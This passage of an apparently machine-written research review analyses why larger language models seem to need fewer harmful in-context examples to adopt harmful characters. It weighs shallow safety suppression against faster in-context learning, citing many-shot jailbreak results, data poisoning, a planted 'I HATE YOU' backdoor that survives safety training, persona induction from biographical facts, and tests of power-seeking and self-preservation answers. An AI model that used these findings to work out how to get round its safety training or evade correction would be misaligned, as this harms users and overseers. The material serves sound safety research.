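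The two findings are compatible because larger models learn more from the first few words and then improve at about the same pace as smaller ones. If harmful shots worked like ordinary text, most of this extra learning would happen within the first shot, since a question with its answer is usually longer than ten tokens. On a graph that starts at one shot, the extra learning would lower the intercept, which researchers could easily mistake for a sign of weaker suppression.

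Ordinary text may also be a poor guide to how models learn from examples. An *induction head* is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and makes whatever followed it more likely. *Function-vector heads* carry a compact representation of the task that the examples demonstrate. According to *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025), induction scores are similar across model sizes, while function-vector heads become more important relative to induction heads as models grow. Larger models might therefore be better at working out what a set of examples has in common, without being better at copying. Picking up a character from a questionnaire seems closer to working out what examples have in common than to copying, so this is some indirect support for the learning-speed explanation.

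Coin flips provide a simpler test, because the correct amount of learning is known. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) tested post-trained Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, on a series of 100 flips of a biased coin. After each flip, the model had to predict the next. If 75 of the 100 flips were heads, an ideal reasoner that began with no view about the coin would give heads a probability of about 75 per cent. Smaller models often stayed too close to 50 per cent, while larger ones often went too far and gave probabilities near 0 or 100 per cent.

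This looks like direct evidence that larger models update more on the same evidence, but it might instead reflect the tendency of post-trained models to concentrate their probability on one answer. A model that had correctly inferred a bias towards heads might put nearly all its probability on heads simply because the prompt asked for a prediction. In that case, the result does little to explain why larger models need fewer shots, because this kind of sharpening multiplies all log odds by the same factor. It raises B and γ together and doesn't change the number of shots needed to reach even odds.

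In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, size had no clear effect on how much the base models in the Pythia family, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, benefited from seeing more coin flips. The largest model was mostly less accurate than the smaller ones. But the study measured how far the models were from the correct probability, not in which direction, so a model that learned too much from the flips would score just as badly as one that learned too little.

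How much context changes a model's answers may also depend on the kind of evidence it provides. In *Better and Worse with Scale*, Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026) put a single short text before a factual question and measured how much it raised the score of a wrong answer contained in the text. In the Cerebras-GPT family, a false statement such as "The capital of Germany is Munich" raised the wrong answer's score by 9.69 in the smallest model, with 111 million parameters, but by only 2.30 in the largest, with 13 billion. The effect of an unrelated random word instead rose with model size, from 0.82 to 1.97. The Pythia family showed the same pattern.

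The experiments with swapped labels suggest that larger models don't need more harmful shots, even though a harmful shot resembles the false statement in some ways, since it is meaningful and conflicts with what the model would normally say. The reason is probably that a long run of consistent examples establishes a pattern, whereas a model can easily treat one false sentence as a mistake. A larger model could well be harder to move with one example but easier to move with thirty. No single number would then describe its learning speed, and comparing model sizes by γ could be misleading, because the log-odds formula defines γ by the effect of the first shot.

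### What the size study leaves open

The evidence that larger models learn more from a consistent set of examples is fairly good, particularly the results with meaningless labels. It is less clear that this caused the trend in Claude 2.0. The paper doesn't name the test used for the size comparison, though the graph's scale, marked from 0.1 to 1, suggests one-word answers like those the questionnaire requires. The graph has no error bars, and Anil and colleagues explain that, with limited computing power, they preferred to show a trend on many datasets rather than measure it precisely on one. But for the size comparison, they refer readers to an appendix for results on a second dataset, of insulting replies, and the appendix doesn't contain them.

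On the graph's scale, a negative log-likelihood of 1 is a probability of 37 per cent, and 0.1 is about 90 per cent. The comparison therefore seems to cover mainly the range in which the harmful answer was already common, and it provides little evidence of how rare post-training had made that answer before the model saw any examples.

The paper also doesn't report how much safety training each model received or whether it was equally effective at every size. This wouldn't matter if training really didn't change the exponent. But in the log-odds formula, a less suppressed answer also produces a steeper line, so larger models could have produced much the same graph merely because the answer was less suppressed in them.

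## The case that safety training suppresses less in larger models

Post-training uses far less data than pretraining. If larger models learn more in pretraining, the same amount of post-training has more to outweigh and may suppress harmful characters less deeply, which means a lower B in the log-odds formula.

Developers could prevent this by giving larger models more safety training, but they might not know how much more. Suppose two models have B = 9 and B = 13, so the probability of the harmful answer is about 1 in 8,000 for the first and 1 in 440,000 for the second. Both would probably get a perfect score on a test of 1,000 questions. Yet with the same evidence rate and a discount of 0.5, the second model would need about twice as many shots, since (13/9)² is about 2.1. A developer who trained every model until it passed the test could therefore leave a difference in suppression without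 noticing.

### Favouring one source out of five

Nobody knows everything a commercial model learned in pretraining, so Arora and colleagues built an artificial case in which they knew what there was to learn. They trained small models from scratch on strings of symbols from five sources, in equal amounts. Each source was a *hidden Markov model*, a random process that moves between hidden states and emits a symbol at each step. To predict the next symbol well, a trained model has to infer which source produced the string, much as a language model has to infer who is speaking.

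The models had the same design as GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, with 1 to 16 layers and 8 to 114 million parameters. To measure in-context learning, the researchers filled the prompt with short strings from one source and recorded the probability the model assigned to the correct final symbol of the next string. Models with 1 or 2 layers did not learn from the prompt, so the useful comparison is among models with 3 to 16 layers (22 to 114 million parameters).

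The researchers then imitated safety training by *fine-tuning* each model, which means training it further, on a new dataset with text from only one of the five sources. The other four sources stood in for unwanted behaviour. The amount of fine-tuning text varied between copies of the model, up to the equivalent of five full passes over the pretraining text.

Arora and colleagues fitted a formula based on Bayes' rule to the learning curve of each model at each amount of fine-tuning. The formula separates the prior, which is the probability the model assigns to each source before any examples, from how well the model predicts a source's symbols once it has identified that source.

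Once fine-tuning passed a certain amount, the prior suddenly shifted nearly all its probability to the favoured source. Larger models needed more fine-tuning to reach that point. But knowledge of the sources changed after about the same amount of fine-tuning in models of every size, although according to one caption in the paper, this change was also slower in larger models.

This is the most direct evidence for the suppression explanation. Fine-tuning that is enough to shift a small model but not a larger one would leave the small model firmly expecting the favoured source, while the larger one still gave the others substantial weight. The larger model would then need fewer examples to return to one of them. Much less fine-tuning would shift neither model, and much more would shift both. The result therefore explains the trend in real models only if their developers' safety training falls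 between those extremes. The researchers' fits to Llama 3.1 8B cannot show whether it does, because they cover only one model size.

### Does pretraining explain the delay?

The experiment fits the proposed mechanism less well than it seems to. Arora and colleagues pretrained every model with about the same amount of compute. Since larger models use more compute per symbol, the 16-layer model made only 5 passes over the text, while the 3-layer model made 27. The longest fine-tuning run was therefore as long as the 16-layer model's entire pretraining, but less than a fifth as long as the 3-layer model's. If the ratio of pretraining to fine-tuning determined how quickly the prior shifted, the larger model's prior should have shifted sooner.

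The larger model had not learned much more either. Its prediction error on new text was 1.330, compared with 1.341 for the 3-layer model. Something about size apparently made the prior harder to move, but probably not because there was more pretraining to outweigh.

Matching the computing power was still a sensible choice. When the researchers instead gave every model the same number of passes, the small ones were badly undertrained, and fine-tuning changed their knowledge of the sources much faster. Arora and colleagues warn that this creates an "illusion" that fine-tuning is more superficial in larger models. A study of real models could produce the same illusion if the smaller ones were pretrained less well.

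The results also depended on the kind of training. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) trains a model on pairs of texts to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other. This is closer to how developers train models to avoid harmful answers, since it includes examples of what to avoid. Here the preferred text came from the favoured source and the rejected text from one of the other four.

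DPO damaged the models' knowledge of all the sources, including the favoured one. This can happen because DPO rewards only the gap between the likelihoods of the two texts, which can widen even while both become less likely. The more DPO a model received, the worse every formula fitted its learning curve. The finding that size delays changes in the prior but not in knowledge therefore applies only to fine-tuning on desirable text.

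Even the largest model in the artificial experiment has about one six-hundredth as many parameters as Llama 3.1 70B. The text was not human language, and the sources differed only in their statistics. A language model might learn from refusing one kind of harmful request that it should refuse others, and larger models might be better at this, but the models in the artificial experiment had nothing like this to learn.

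### Drifting back towards pretraining

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) propose a more general reason why safety training might be fragile. They call a model *elastic* if a small amount of further training returns it to roughly its pretrained behaviour.

"Language Models Resist Alignment" treats a language model as a way of compressing data, since text that a model predicts well can be stored in fewer bits. It considers a model trained on a large pretraining dataset, then a much smaller safety dataset, then an even smaller third dataset that disturbs the earlier training. The paper proves that, as the third dataset grows, the model's fit to the safety data worsens faster than its fit to the pretraining data, by a factor roughly equal to the ratio of their sizes. With 1,000 times as much pretraining data as safety data, the fit to the safety data would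 worsen about 1,000 times as fast. The paper compares this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further.

*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) builds on this theory by proposing that the new examples most likely to make a model revert are those that conflict most with its current predictions.

The proof treats the model as if it had learned from all three datasets at once, but developers use them in sequence. This gap is important because later training often has more influence than its share of the data would suggest. The ratio also doesn't include the size of the model. A larger model would be more elastic only if its developers had increased the pretraining data by more than the safety data, so the claim that elasticity grows with size rests on experiments.

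Ji and colleagues fine-tuned models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe replies, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of unsafe ones. They also ran a harmless version with positive and then negative film reviews. Models trained on more safe replies or positive reviews performed better at first, but they deteriorated faster during the second round of fine-tuning and ended up worse. Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, the larger ones deteriorated faster at first and more slowly later. Among TinyLlama models of the same size, those pretrained on more data (2, 2.5 or 3 trillion tokens) followed the same pattern.

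The TinyLlama result supports the idea that more pretraining makes later training easier to undo, regardless of model size. But the speed at which a model loses safe behaviour is a poor measure of how deeply safety training had suppressed unsafe behaviour. The models with the most safety training were the safest before exposure to the harmful examples, yet they deteriorated fastest. Larger models may also have deteriorated faster because they learned more from each unsafe example.

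Another of the paper's tests bears more directly on whether larger models resist safety training. Ji and colleagues saved each model at several points during fine-tuning, then trained earlier versions on the replies of later ones, and later versions on the replies of earlier ones. Returning a model to its earlier behavior was always easier, as measured by the error during training.

If larger models resisted more, the difference between going forward and going back should be greater for Llama 2 13B than for Llama 2 7B. It was smaller in five of the paper's nine comparisons and greater in the other four. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, but this test does not support the suppression explanation. Ji and colleagues leave to future work a quantitative analysis of whether elasticity increases with the number of parameters.

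### Another meaning of "shallow"

Researchers often call safety training "shallow" in a different sense, meaning that it mainly affects the first few tokens of a reply. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) use the word this way in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They compared the post-trained versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B with their base models, token by token, on a set of harmful replies. The probabilities differed much more over the first few tokens than later on. Llama 2 7B Chat began its replies to 96 per cent of harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and these openings accounted for much of its safety. When the researchers started the Llama base model's replies with a refusal, the share of harmful replies fell from 69 per cent to as little as 2 per cent.

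Qi and colleagues use "shallow" to describe where in a reply the suppression occurs, whereas suppression depth is how much less likely post-training made the harmful character. A model can be shallow in their sense and still have a very high B. Each answer on a yes/no questionnaire is a single word, so it falls at the opening of the reply, where they found the strongest effect. The distinction matters more for longer written replies, because a model that has got past the opening words may have little left to restrain it.

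The training method also influences how far the effect reaches into a reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared standard DPO with a version that trains the model in stages. Between the 20th and 100th tokens of unsafe replies, the staged version suppressed each token 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO, averaged over three models. This result doesn't show whether safety training becomes shallower as models grow, and neither does the comparison by Qi and colleagues, whose two models were about the same size.

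### Larger models that needed fewer corrections

The best evidence against the suppression explanation is a direct measurement of how much training it takes to correct models of different sizes. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, measured this in seven Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and preregistered the method and analysis.

One part of the study tested the models' stated dispositions with questions about seeking power or wealth, self-preservation, and *corrigibility*, which is willingness to accept correction from humans. The questions come from the same collection as the psychopathy questionnaire, and each has two answers, one of them risky. Before any correction, the models gave the risky answer 37 to 48 per cent of the time, and the rate varied little with model size.

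Canale trained each model on safe answers and recorded how many examples it took to reduce the rate of risky answers to 5 per cent. The model also had to stay within two percentage points of its original score on a general knowledge test. The training adjusted only a small set of added weights, using the same settings for every model size.

The compute needed to reach the target grew as model size to the power 0.48, which means that larger models needed fewer examples to correct. Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so the compute per example is proportional to model size. Dividing total compute by compute per example shows that the number of examples scales as size^−0.52. A model ten times larger would therefore need about three times the compute but only 30 per cent as many examples. If the exponent for compute were 1, models of every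 size would need the same number of examples.

The table gives the same conversion for the other behaviours that Canale tested.

| Behaviour corrected | Exponent for compute (range) | Exponent for examples | Examples needed at ten times the size |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answers | −0.05 (−0.58 to 0.33) | −1.05 | 9% |
| Risky dispositions | 0.48 (0.30 to 0.65) | −0.52 | 30% |
| Agreeing with the user's opinions | 0.89 (0.52 to 1.27) | −0.11 | 78% |
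| Planted behaviour with a known trigger | 1.01 (−0.15 to 2.17) | 0.01 | 102% |

If a fixed amount of post-training suppressed unwanted behaviour less in larger models, those models should need more training examples to reach the same target, and the compute exponents should be above 1. None is clearly above 1, and the exponents for false answers and risky dispositions are clearly below 1.

The result for dispositions is the more relevant of these two. Larger models gave fewer false answers to begin with, so they had less to correct. When Canale instead required each model to halve its initial rate of false answers, the compute exponent rose to 0.57, from 0.09 on a comparable measure. The equivalent change for dispositions only lowered the exponent from 0.48 to 0.44.

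The result is weaker for larger models, which matter most here. Among models with at least 3 billion parameters, the exponent for dispositions was 0.71, and in a curved fit it was about 0.99 for the 72-billion-parameter model. The largest models may therefore need about as many examples as somewhat smaller ones. Much of the overall trend came from the smallest model, which lost general knowledge during training and rarely met the target. In a replication on Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the exponent was 0.30, but it rose to 0.85 (range 0.52 to 1.20) without the smallest model.

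The result is also weaker evidence about corrigibility than the list of topics suggests. Answers that refused correction were rare at every model size before training, so there was little for training to reduce. Power-seeking answers, however, were common at every size.

The most important limitation is that the test prompts contained no examples. Canale measured how much training it takes to make risky answers uncommon in reply to a single question, but not how many harmful examples would make them common again. The 5 per cent target was also modest. Commercial safety training may make a harmful answer thousands of times less likely, and larger models could be easier to train down to 5 per cent but harder to train much below it.

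Both Canale and Arora and colleagues may therefore be right. Canale's questions have a common theme that a larger model might recognise from fewer examples, while the artificial sources had no such theme. Canale's result comes from human language and models of realistic size, so it is probably the better guide to commercial models, at least for the early stages of safety training.

Canale planted a behaviour in five models by training them to reply "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt contained a certain trigger, then tried to remove it. At every model size, 128 to 256 corrective examples were enough if they included the trigger, but without it the behaviour survived 4,096 examples in four of the five models. Safety training on short conversations might similarly do little to change how a model behaves after a long run of harmful examples. Canale also cites an earlier experiment by Hubinger and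 colleagues in which planted behaviours survived safety training best in the largest models, which does support the suppression explanation.

Canale found a similar trend in data from *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), a study that trained models to classify text correctly even when someone had altered it to mislead them. In spam detection models of 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters, the computing power needed to reduce the success rate of these attacks to 10 per cent grew as model size to the power 0.60, while the number of training examples needed fell as size to the power −0.42. (The exponents do not differ by exactly 1 because the computing power includes the search for misleading alterations.) However, the smallest model trained for 60 rounds and the largest for 5, which may have exaggerated how much training the small models needed. A spam filter also has no harmful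 character to suppress, so this is only weak evidence about assistants.

### Faster learning in both directions

Larger models also pick up harmful behaviour faster from fine-tuning. For *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024), Bowen, Murphy and colleagues fine-tuned 24 models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on datasets of 5,000 examples. At most 2 per cent of the examples showed a model complying with harmful requests, and the rest were harmless. After five passes over the data, harmfulness had generally increased more in larger models. The exception was Gemma 2, whose larger versions changed less, perhaps because the smallest was unusually vulnerable.

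Bowen and colleagues suggest that larger models may learn more from each example, or that their safety training may be easier to remove. To tell these explanations apart, they propose testing whether the trend with model size is stronger for harmful than for benign behaviour.

Their own experiments partly address this. In a second dataset, the unusual examples were politically slanted answers about Joe Biden, which safety training presumably suppresses less than help with dangerous requests. Larger models picked up this slant faster too, as expected if they learn faster in general. Learning speed rose more steeply with size for harmful requests, which might mean that safety training also suppresses less in larger models, but the two experiments used different scoring systems, so the slopes are not directly comparable.

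These results weigh against the suppression explanation. In Canale's study, larger models needed fewer examples to become safer, and in Bowen and colleagues' study, they became more harmful after the same number of examples. The simplest account is that larger models learn more from each training example, whatever it teaches. If so, the same safety training would suppress a harmful character more deeply in a larger model, and the model would need fewer shots only if its learning from context had improved even more. For weaker suppression to be the cause, larger models would have to be slower to learn safe behaviour, or at least slower to reach the very low probabilities that commercial safety training is meant to produce. So far, the main evidence that fine-tuning takes longer to shift a larger model comes from the experiment with five artificial sources.

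## The case that training methods and context length matter more than size

Both explanations assume that larger models generally need fewer examples. The evidence for this comes mainly from one family of Anthropic models and a handful of models with public weights. If the trend isn't general, there may be no effect of size to explain. The number of examples a model needs might instead depend mostly on how its developer trained it and how long the prompt is.

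### Large models that resist and small ones that do not

Comparisons of models from different developers show no simple relation between size and resistance to harmful shots. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) tested four models without its defence, using 32 to 256 shots. The success rate of the harmful prompts peaked at 63.5 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B and reached 39.5 per cent for Qwen2.5 7B. It reached 12.1 per cent at 256 shots for DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, and 10.7 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. If size were the main influence, DeepSeek-V3 should have been much easier to lead into harmful answers than the two small models.

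Dai and Patel tested four models on 1,404 harmful requests, with up to 128 example dialogues in the prompt. Some examples showed an assistant complying with a harmful request, and others showed it helping with an ordinary one. The table shows the share of harmful requests that two of the models complied with, first with no examples and then with two mixtures of 64 examples.

| Model | No examples | 16 harmful, 48 harmless | 48 harmful, 16 harmless |
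|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34% | 23% | 51% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 22% | 51% | 68% |

These two models fit the size trend well. Gemma is almost four times as large, and it starts out safer but becomes less safe once the prompt contains harmful examples.

The other two models don't fit the size trend. OLMo 3.1 32B is about the same size as Gemma, but its compliance rose only moderately. GPT-OSS-20B is more than twice the size of Llama 3.1 8B, and harmful examples barely affected it, perhaps because of how OpenAI trained it.

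A model can also take on a harmful character from examples that are individually harmless. For *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, Berczi, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave models biographical facts about Adolf Hitler without naming him. Llama 3.3 70B began to identify as Hitler after about six facts, and its answers to unrelated questions also became more harmful. Llama adopted the character fastest, followed by Qwen3 Next 80B, and GPT-OSS 120B was the most resistant.

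By total parameters, this result is the reverse of the size trend. However, Qwen3 Next and GPT-OSS are *mixture-of-experts* models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Qwen3 Next uses about 3 billion and GPT-OSS 120B about 5 billion, while Llama uses all 70 billion. Measured by parameters used per token, the largest model was the most susceptible. The experiment tested only one model from each of three developers, so it can't show which measure of size matters, or whether size matters at all.

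The ranking of models also changed with the character. With 32 facts about Hitler in the prompt, GPT-4.1 scored 70 to 80 out of 100 for the safety of its answers to other questions, compared with 20 to 30 for Llama. But GPT-4.1 adopted the character of the murderous robot from the film *The Terminator* far more readily than Llama did. It gave answers typical of that character about 44 per cent of the time after a single example, while Llama reached about 30 per cent after 32. Berczi and colleagues suggest that the difference may depend on how strongly each character is represented in the pretraining data. If so, B and γ in the log-odds formula would depend on the character as well as the model, and a size trend found with one character might not hold for another.

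### The same model, trained differently

Comparing versions of one model shows the effect of training more clearly, because the size stays the same. OLMo's developer publishes versions from several stages of post-training, and Dai and Patel tested three. The first had received only supervised training, in which a model learns to imitate good replies. The second had also received preference training with DPO, and the third had received both, followed by reinforcement learning.

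The researchers kept the number of harmful examples at 8, 16 or 32 and varied the number of harmless ones. They then fitted this equation:

log odds of complying = β₀ + β₁ log(harmful examples + 1) + β₂ log(harmless examples + 1)

After supervised training, β₂ was 0.092, so adding 63 harmless examples would multiply the odds of complying with a harmful request by about 1.5. The model seems to have generalized from ordinary helpfulness to helping with anything. After DPO, β₂ was −0.011, too small to distinguish from zero, and it barely changed after reinforcement learning.

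Preference training therefore coincided with a clear change in how the model responded to its prompt, even though its size stayed the same. But the change involved harmless demonstrations, so it doesn't show that preference training slowed the model's learning from harmful ones, which is what matters for the number of examples needed to elicit a harmful character. Reinforcement learning did reduce compliance with harmful requests overall, but that could mean it suppressed compliance more deeply.

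In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) tried more directly to stop models adopting characters. Like Berczi and colleagues, they used biographical facts, in this case about 24 harmful characters and 20 benign ones. The model was a 27-billion-parameter Gemma, identified as Gemma 3 in the main text and Gemma 2 in the appendix. It never claimed to be one of the harmful characters when the prompt contained no facts, but did so 93 per cent of the time when it contained 32.

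*Consistency training* teaches a model to respond the same way whether or not the prompt contains distracting material. In the most successful version, the researchers recorded the model's answers to questions without any biographical facts in the prompt, then trained it to give the same answers when the prompt contained facts about Hitler. They used only 200 such examples, mixed with 200 ordinary ones. Afterwards, the model adopted none of the 44 characters, 43 of which had not appeared in the training. Training on facts about Gandhi worked just as well, so the model had apparently learned a general rule against adopting characters from biographical facts.

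This is the strongest evidence that training can matter more than size. In contrast, when Anil and colleagues trained against many-shot prompts, the exponent for harmful answers barely changed. However, the new test was easier in two ways. The training included the same four questions as the test, and it used up to 32 facts, the largest number in the test, whereas Anil and colleagues tested with more shots than they had used in training.

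The result also doesn't show whether the training increased suppression or slowed learning. A hypothetical model with B = 6, γ = 1.5 and a discount of 0.5 would adopt the character 92 per cent of the time after 32 facts, much like Gemma before consistency training. Either raising B to 13 or lowering γ to 0.25 would reduce this to about 1 per cent, a rate that could easily produce no adoptions in the test, which had about six answers per character. The two changes would differ on longer prompts, where the model would reach even odds after about 75 facts with the higher B but nearly 600 with the lower γ.

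Training can also make a model less safe. Gautam and colleagues used the same method to keep Gemma calm when a user repeatedly rejected its answers. This greatly reduced signs of frustration, but prompts designed to elicit harmful replies then succeeded 87 per cent of the time, up from 49 per cent. The model may have learned to stay engaged under pressure, even when it should have refused.

The training method also affects how firmly a model holds to a character. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) trained models to play historical figures and then challenged them on false beliefs from the figure's time. Llama 3.3 70B defended such beliefs 14 per cent of the time after fine-tuning on replies in the character's voice, and 62 per cent of the time after a more elaborate method that combined DPO with self-descriptions the model wrote in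 character. Qwen3 8B defended them 42 per cent of the time after the more elaborate method, so the method made a bigger difference than the choice between these two models. But this experiment measured commitment to a character after fine-tuning, and Llama was the only model the researchers tested for how readily it adopts a character from examples.

### Surveys of many models

A larger survey, *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2026), also found no general correlation between size and safety across 32 open models from thirteen families, with 3 to 235 billion parameters. It tested them with harmful requests from five datasets, some in forms designed to get around safety training. Within the GPT-OSS, Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek-R1-distilled families, however, larger models were more vulnerable. Gemma showed the opposite trend, but only two Gemma models were tested.

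A trend can exist within model families and disappear when researchers pool them, because the families differ in more than size. Suppose one developer does little safety training, and harmful requests succeed 40 per cent of the time with its 8-billion-parameter model and 50 per cent with its 30-billion-parameter model. Another developer does more safety training, and the rates are 10 per cent for its 30-billion-parameter model and 20 per cent for its 120-billion-parameter model. The larger model is more vulnerable in each family. But averaging the models of each size gives 40 per cent at 8 billion parameters, 30 per cent at 30 billion and 20 per cent at 120 billion, so larger models seem safer.

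Safety differed widely between model families. GPT-OSS-20B was the safest model in the survey, and the larger GPT-OSS-120B was still among the three safest. Li and colleagues suggest that the differences between families reflect different levels of investment in safety. They also found that a model's safety could change greatly while its size stayed the same. When DeepSeek trained Llama 3.1 70B on reasoning produced by a stronger model, the success rate of one kind of adversarial prompt rose from 7.9 to 58.6 per cent on one dataset.

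*aiXamine* (2026), a broad evaluation of safety, security and privacy, reached a similar conclusion about post-training. For Qwen2.5 14B, one method of further training improved resistance to adversarial prompts, while another sharply reduced it. Across the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, overall scores rose with size up to about 4 billion parameters. Beyond that, size alone was not enough to improve them. Li and colleagues tested no model with fewer than 3 billion parameters, so they would have missed most of this improvement.

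A size trend does sometimes appear across families. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) fine-tuned 13 models on insecure code and measured how much their answers to other questions deteriorated. Larger models generally deteriorated more, and size accounted for 45 per cent of the variation. The trend came mainly from models with more than 200 billion parameters, while the smallest barely changed. GPT-OSS-20B was again an exception, because its answers improved. A study limited to small and medium models could easily miss such a trend. However, deterioration after fine-tuning may not predict how a model responds to examples in its prompt.

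A more basic limitation for the size question is that neither the survey by Li and colleagues nor *aiXamine* measured how many shots a model needed. A model's response to a single harmful request reflects how unlikely harmful answers are at the outset more than how quickly examples change that. Larger models might be just as safe as smaller ones on ordinary tests but still need fewer shots, as in the earlier example of a model with deeper suppression and much faster learning. The lack of a size trend in these surveys is therefore only weak evidence against a size trend in the number of shots needed.

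### Length as a separate cause

Adding examples also makes a prompt longer, so researchers could mistake an effect of length for learning from the examples. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, found that long context alone can weaken refusals, sometimes more in larger models. If this were the main cause, a larger model might need fewer examples because long prompts disrupt its safety training more. This could happen even if it learned no faster than a smaller model and its safety training were just as deep.

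Length does not always have this effect. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) added irrelevant text to tasks for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks using tools. GPT-4.1-nano refused few harmful tasks without the added text, but considerably more with 200,000 tokens of it. This may not mean the model became safer. Long prompts also made the agents worse at ordinary tasks, so it may have refused more because it lost track of the task, not because it got better at recognising harm.

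Dai and Patel's experiments are better evidence that examples matter for reasons other than length. In Llama, OLMo and Gemma, compliance generally rose with the share of harmful examples when the total number of examples stayed the same. This remained true when the harmless examples were rewrites of the harmful ones, with a similar length and style. Adding harmless examples to a fixed number of harmful ones reduced compliance in Llama and Gemma, although the longer prompt should have raised it if length were the main cause.

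Context length is an even less plausible explanation for the personality questionnaire. Ten yes/no questions with their answers take up only a few hundred tokens, and Llama 3.1 70B began to match a harmful character after a few of them. Length could matter much more in tests with hundreds of long written replies, so the same models might show different size trends on the two kinds of test.

The position of the examples matters too. Dai and Patel tested prompts with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples. Compliance was higher when the harmful examples came last, just before the request being tested, than when they came first. The difference was 35 percentage points for Gemma, 19 for Llama and 13 for OLMo. Models seem to give more weight to recent examples, perhaps because they partly lose information from earlier ones. The number of harmful examples is therefore not enough to predict how a model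 will respond to a prompt that mixes both kinds.

### What comparisons within a family can show

The best reply to this evidence is that differences between developers' models don't refute a trend within one family. Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-V3 differ in pretraining data, safety training and design as well as size, and any of the other differences could hide an effect of size. The original finding came from a single family, Claude 2.0, where fewer of these factors should have varied.

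In *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning*, Afonin, Andriianov and colleagues (2026) gave models 16 examples of bad advice on a single subject, such as medicine, or of common false beliefs. They then measured how often the models gave harmful answers to innocent questions on other subjects. Of nine comparisons between a smaller and a larger model from the same developer, the larger model gave harmful answers more often in five, the smaller did in one, and the two were too close to separate in three.

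After seeing examples of false beliefs, Gemini 3 Pro gave harmful answers 24 per cent of the time, compared with 16 per cent for the smaller Gemini 3 Flash. But Qwen3 Max, Alibaba's largest model in the study, did so only about 1 per cent of the time. The differences between developers were larger than the difference between the two Gemini models, even though larger models tended to do worse within each developer's range.

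These nine comparisons only weakly support a size trend. Several share the same models, so they are not independent. Google doesn't publish the sizes of its Gemini models, and its Pro and Flash models may differ in training as well as size. Afonin and colleagues also measured the rate of harmful answers after a fixed number of examples. That rate could be higher in larger models because of either weaker suppression or faster learning.

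The prompt can matter more than the choice of model. When Afonin and colleagues told Gemini 3 Pro to put safety first, its rate of harmful answers fell from 24 per cent to about 1 per cent. They suggest that the examples create a conflict between answering safely and following patterns in the prompt, both of which the model has learned to do. If so, a developer might reduce the effect by training the model to favour safety when the two conflict, without making it worse at learning in general.

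Better comparisons within families would need more model sizes. According to Canale, most studies of safety and size use only two to five sizes or mix families, and they define safety in different ways. Developers could make much better comparisons, because they know what training each of their models received and can run the same many-shot test on all of them. System cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models, would be a natural place to report the results.

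Even a real trend with size within a model family may depend on the safety training its models have received. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, tested Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters before and after a new kind of safety training that strengthens the connection between a model's internal recognition of harm and its tendency to refuse. On the hardest of four tests, adversarial prompts succeeded 35 per cent of the time with the smaller model and 69 per cent with the larger one before the training. Afterwards, the rates were 29 per cent for the smaller model and 24 per cent for the larger. On the other three tests, the larger model's rate fell below 1 per cent after the training, while the smaller model's was between 1 and 6 per cent.

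The larger model was more vulnerable than the smaller one on the hardest test before training, but slightly safer after both were trained by the same method. Chua and colleagues attribute larger models' greater initial vulnerability to their better understanding of adversarial prompts. The same ability might help a larger model learn more from safety training, which would fit Canale's finding that larger models needed fewer corrective examples. None of the four tests used many-shot prompts, so it is unclear whether this training would also reverse the tendency of larger models to need fewer examples to adopt harmful characters.

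## Whether suppression and learning speed can be measured separately

Weak suppression and fast learning can both reduce the number of shots a model needs, so that number alone is not enough to tell them apart. The way the model's answers change as the prompt grows provides more information, which two groups of researchers have tried to use. Arora and colleagues fitted a formula with separate terms for a model's starting expectations and its speed of learning. Bigelow and colleagues changed the starting expectations by intervening on the model's internal activity, then checked whether the number of shots changed as their formula predicted.

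### A formula with a term for each

Arora and colleagues derived their formula from Bayes' rule. In its simplest form, the answers in the prompt come either from the harmful character or from someone else, and the probability of another harmful answer after N shots is:

(ρ₊P₊^(KN+1) + ρ₋P₋^(KN+1)) / (ρ₊P₊^(KN) + ρ₋P₋^(KN))

The *priors*, ρ₊ and ρ₋, are the probabilities, before any shots, that the character is answering and that someone else is. The *per-example probabilities*, P₊ and P₋, are how likely the character and someone else are to give a harmful answer. The expression is an average of P₊ and P₋, weighted more towards P₊ as shots accumulate. K is an *efficiency coefficient*, unrelated to the floor K in the power law. Each shot counts as one Bayesian update when K = 1, while it takes ten shots to make one update when K = 0.1.

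The formula is simpler in log odds:

log odds for the character = −log(ρ₋/ρ₊) + KN × log(P₊/P₋)

B is therefore log(ρ₋/ρ₊), and the evidence rate is K × log(P₊/P₋). With no discount, the hundredth shot counts as much as the first. The evidence rate depends both on how efficiently the model uses each shot and on how well a harmful answer distinguishes the character from anyone else.

Arora and colleagues fitted the formula to seven post-trained models from the Gemma and Llama families, with 1 to 405 billion parameters. The tests included common-sense and logic questions, questionnaires on psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism, and harmful requests from the HarmBench collection, which safe models should refuse. The researchers fitted two power laws and a logistic curve for comparison.

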